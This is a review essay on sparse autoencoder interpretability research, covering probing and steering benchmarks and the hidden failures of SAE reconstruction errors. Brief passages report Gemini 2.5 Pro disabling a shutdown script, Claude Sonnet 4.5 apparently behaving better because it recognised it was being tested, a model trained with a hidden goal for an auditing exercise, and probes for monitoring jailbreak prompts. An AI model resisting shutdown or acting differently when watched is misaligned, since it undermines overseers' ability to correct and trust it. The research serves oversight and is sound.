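Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score makes SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the method that did best on validation data before looking at the test data, as a practitioner would. They did this once with only the ordinary classifiers and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

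They then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, limiting one class to only 5% of examples, or randomly flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. The main results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, using the highest value of each latent across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the raw probes still used only the last token. When the raw probes could also use every token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they worked harder on the alternative.

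One objection is that the experiment used the same layer for every task. A concept might occupy a few clean latents at another layer, and a raw probe is less affected by the wrong layer because it can combine many weak traces of the concept. According to the discussion of the results, this probably favours raw probes a little, but not enough to change the outcome.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

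In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to real monitoring. They trained probes on the Gemma 2 9B chat model to recognise prompts from users who want to do harm. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

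Probes on a few latents were expected to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because they have less room to learn quirks of the training data. But a linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap.

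It isn't clear why. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not capture it in a few latents. The dictionary may also lack some of the relevant directions. Smith and colleagues suspect that both explanations are partly right. They add that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had used SAE latents to find and remove misleading patterns in the training data, which also helped the raw probe.

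Partly because of these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the team's new approach, which is to pick a task with a measurable result and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes, or reading what the model writes as it reasons. The team regrets having spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity without knowing what a smaller error would let anyone do. Nanda (2025) also argued for tying research to tasks that connect to a safety goal in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

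The team investigated one of its examples without using activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown had priority, it always complied.

### Steering a model through latents

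A latent that detects a concept might still be useless for changing what the model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. The researchers took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained it and difficult counterexamples that used a related word in another sense.

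In the steering half, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to work the concept into the answer. A language model rated the result from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

which is close to zero if any one of the three is. The simplest competitor was a difference of averages, which takes the mean activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the mean on texts without it, and adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

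| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The two SAE rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the poor detection, since using 144 labelled examples instead of its label to choose the latent raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words did almost as well (last row), which makes that gain less impressive. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered badly, so finding a direction that correlates with a concept does not guarantee that the model's output depends on it.

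In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench understated the performance of SAEs. They labelled latents using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They gave a latent a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but below prompting.

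However, the LoRA result came from AxBench's original concepts, and the Stack Exchange tags seem to be easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the score for the concept's presence rose almost to the level of prompting, which easier tags alone wouldn't explain. Their most useful finding may be that latents chosen only for what they respond to usually had the matching effect on the output. Also filtering for latents with a strong effect improved the scores only modestly. Some latents therefore seem to work well for steering, and Neuronpedia's labels seem to be a poor way to find them.

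Steering is also a lenient test of compression. Jørgensen and Hansen changed one latent, decoded the result, and added back the original reconstruction error:

x_new = x̂(changed latents) + (x − x̂)

Nothing that the dictionary had missed was lost, so good steering doesn't show that the latents would be enough without it.

Keeping only the latents that people can interpret is a further compression, and it can discard latents that matter. In 2024, Conmy and Nanda broke down two existing steering vectors for the 2019 model GPT-2 XL into latents. One vector steered the model toward angry text, and a single anger latent worked better than the whole vector, although it made up only 16% of the total latent activity at its token. The other steered the model toward text about weddings, and keeping only its obviously relevant latents made steering much worse. Some latents that mattered were active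 on the contrasting prompt, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and Conmy and Nanda couldn't explain why subtracting them made such a difference.

### Failures that averages hide

Suppose the tokens a researcher cares about make up a share q of the data. If all tokens vary equally, the published error is

average error = (1 − q) × error on other tokens + q × error on these tokens

If a dictionary misses all of the variance on one token in 10,000 and 10% on the rest, the average missed is 10.009%, too close to 10% for anyone to notice the failure. This happened with Goodfire's low-precision dictionaries, whose errors on first tokens were more than 20 times as large even though their benchmark scores were normal.

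The Google DeepMind tests contain another. To see whether the information about harmful intent survives compression at all, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions and compared them with probes on the original activations:

| Dictionary | AUROC lost, familiar prompts | AUROC lost, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

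On familiar prompts, the probe on reconstructions misranks about one more pair of prompts in 500 than the probe on raw activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it misranks about one pair in 20, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the raw probe. A monitor has to deal with attacks its developers didn't anticipate, so the results on unfamiliar prompts matter more. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so the difficulty of choosing a few latents can't explain the loss.

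An individual latent can fail the same way. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues used a single latent to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". Its AUROC was 0.99 on English texts but fell to 0.64 when they were translated into French, because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the texts it was based on.

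They also asked a language model to rank the latents in three such probes by how relevant their descriptions were, and dropped the least relevant. On two tasks this raised AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052, but the third task seemed to need all eight of its latents. Most of the loss remained, so irrelevant latents weren't its main cause.

Dictionaries with nearly the same sparsity and reconstruction scores can also support different conclusions. Delisle and Tan trained several TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that only 6.4% of the 50 most important latents recurred between runs. When they added a small penalty on the latents' values, 94.9% recurred. Sparsity (L0) barely changed, from 64.0 to 63.5, and the unexplained variance outside the activations' dominant direction stayed at 13.9%.

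Leaving out the first token of each text is an easy remedy, but it doesn't always work. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% because massive activations also occur on later tokens.

Average scores for readability have a similar weakness. Most papers score a sample of latents and give each one equal weight, but Smith and colleagues argue that a latent should count in proportion to how often it is active. Imagine a dictionary with 16,000 latents that are each active on one token in 10,000 and score 0.9, plus 50 latents that are active on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is about 0.90. Weighted by activity it is

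(16,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5 × 0.1) / (16,000 × 0.0001 + 50 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15

Of the 27 or so latents that are active on a typical token, 25 would be unreadable.

Better reconstruction hasn't reliably improved results on tasks either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probes trained on the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The earlier GPT-4 dictionary also had a good score, but replacing the model's activations with its reconstructions reduced performance to that of a model trained with only a tenth of the effective compute.

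### What the errors contain

Some researchers call the part of an activation that a dictionary misses its dark matter. If this part were noise, nobody could predict it from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to do so with a single matrix B:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries, B was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, and about half in typical cases. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of its variation.

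Concepts missing from the dictionary would produce this pattern. If the dictionary has no latent for a direction d of length 1, and d is nearly perpendicular to the directions it does have, the error contains the term (d · x)d, which a matrix can calculate exactly from the activation x. Engels and colleagues checked one other explanation, that SAEs tend to make all their latents slightly too small, and found that it didn't account for the result.

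Wider dictionaries had less of this predictable error, as expected if they learn some of the missing concepts. In the middle layers, though, they had about as much unpredictable error as narrow ones with the same L0. If this trend continues, no practical width will eliminate the unpredictable part. New SAEs trained on that part reconstructed it less well, and their latents were harder to interpret, so it may consist of something that SAEs can't represent. When Engels and colleagues put each part of the error into the forward pass, the loss increased roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the model still uses the unpredictable part.

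They also found that wide dictionaries do badly on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones, so if an important text is reconstructed poorly, a wider dictionary from the same suite may not fix it.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) also finds structure in the errors. It derives a condition that errors must meet for a dictionary to have good reason to leave them out. When dictionaries trained on web text were applied to code, their errors failed this condition, whatever the dictionary's size. The clearest cases were latents that respond to formatting or unusual characters in web text and to whitespace in code. Whitespace matters far more in code, where indentation can determine what a program does, and the dictionary could usefully have represented more of it. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries beat PCA with the same 64 active numbers per token, but still missed 12% to 33% of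 the variance outside the dominant direction.

A dictionary can also lose structure without leaving any error. Earlier work led by Engels had found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, as Engels and colleagues mention. Suppose a model places the days of the week around a circle, with day number k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Suppose a language model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. To work out which day comes three days after Friday, it could rotate the circle by three sevenths of a turn. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might learn seven perfectly readable latents, one per day, and reconstruct every activation exactly. It would get ideal scores on all the usual measures, but the seven separate latents wouldn't show that the days have an order or that the model calculates by rotation. A researcher could recover the circle by plotting the latents' directions,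 but only if they thought to look for it.

### Circuits with unreadable parts

Errors matter more in circuits because each layer works on the output of earlier layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by replacing all of a model's MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, without correcting the transcoders' errors. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts.

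Their attribution graphs match the output exactly only because of the added error nodes, which nobody can read. The readable share of the explanation is

readable share = influence through latents / (influence through latents + influence through errors)

The share left to the error nodes depends on the prompt and the transcoder. The open transcoders that *CLT-Forge* trained for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B missed a quarter of the variance in the MLP outputs, which gives a rough idea of its size. Pruning the graph removes more.

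An error node has arrows going out but none coming in. If the transcoder for Gemma 2 2B had no latent for Texas, the graph for the Dallas sentence might show an error at layer 12 promoting "Austin", with nothing to show what caused it. A researcher might then overrate the shortcut from Dallas to Austin because it is the only complete path. Errors would rarely cause this mistake if they were noise, but about half of a typical SAE error can be predicted directly from the activation, so any large error node is worth examining. A quick check would be to train a probe for Texas on the full activation at that site.

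### Finding what nobody was looking for

Nearly all of these tests start with an already chosen concept. A researcher who has labelled examples can subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and doesn't need a dictionary. The best argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to label, which tests on known concepts can't measure.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that even an ideal dictionary, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every latent, might lose the probing comparison despite being enormously valuable for working out circuits. Harmful intent, for instance, might depend on hundreds of its latents, too many for a probe that reads only 16. By this argument, losing the comparison is weak evidence about how close today's dictionaries are to the ideal. One respondent conceded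 that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover concepts, but had hoped that SAEs would be useful more broadly.

Some of the clearest discoveries made with dictionaries concern datasets. When Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated their harmful and harmless prompts, they found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Because the flaw is in the data, the dictionary doesn't have to belong to the model under study, and a free Gemma 2 dictionary can check data intended for a much larger model. Smith and colleagues also count proposing hypotheses about what distinguishes two sets of texts among the promising uses of SAEs.

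Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with SAEs, then tried to find them without. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent for full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, where it was most active on punctuation. This method works for the most obvious flaw, but Kantamneni and Engels expect it to miss a flaw that is only the second or third most useful clue, which a list of latents would still show.

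Another latent helped to expose wrong labels. It was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA, a grammar dataset, marks as correct. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the labels. The latent, a probe on raw activations and the original labels were about equally accurate overall when measured against these votes, but the latent did considerably better than the probe on the sentences with wrong labels. The dictionary was trained without the labels, so it couldn't learn their mistakes. Even here, the raw probe also revealed many of the mislabelled sentences once somebody looked for them.

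Auditing exercises are closer to what safety researchers want to do. In a 2025 exercise that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents as a good test of understanding, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams who didn't know the goal to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, and SAEs were among the tools they used. But searching the training data by meaning, which doesn't require activations, also worked well. When AI agents later audited a similar model with a hidden goal, written descriptions of activations helped them reliably, but SAEs did not.

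Auditors can't always search the training data, because outsiders rarely have it and a company may not know which part to search. A dictionary is then more useful than it appears in the comparison. But outsiders without the data usually lack the model's weights too, and without those they can't use a dictionary either.

In another often-cited success, researchers used a circuit of latents to find and remove a gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. This makes the experiment weaker evidence for dictionaries, because the bias depended largely on a few words that anybody could have listed.

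Simple methods have also worked well on a practical problem. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. The rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations. SAE latents did no better than this direction. But the researchers already suspected that the model recognised the tests, so this is another comparison on a known concept.

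The remaining evidence comes from case studies. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits SAEs with showing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead without stating the plan in their output. These are real discoveries, and researchers can confirm them by intervening on the original model, even if the dictionary has errors. But hardly anyone has tested how many such discoveries researchers would have made in the same time by other means. Kantamneni and Engels suggest a benchmark that requires people to do a lot of this exploratory work in a short time. They think SAEs might do best on it, mainly because sites like Neuronpedia already provide the dictionaries and labels.
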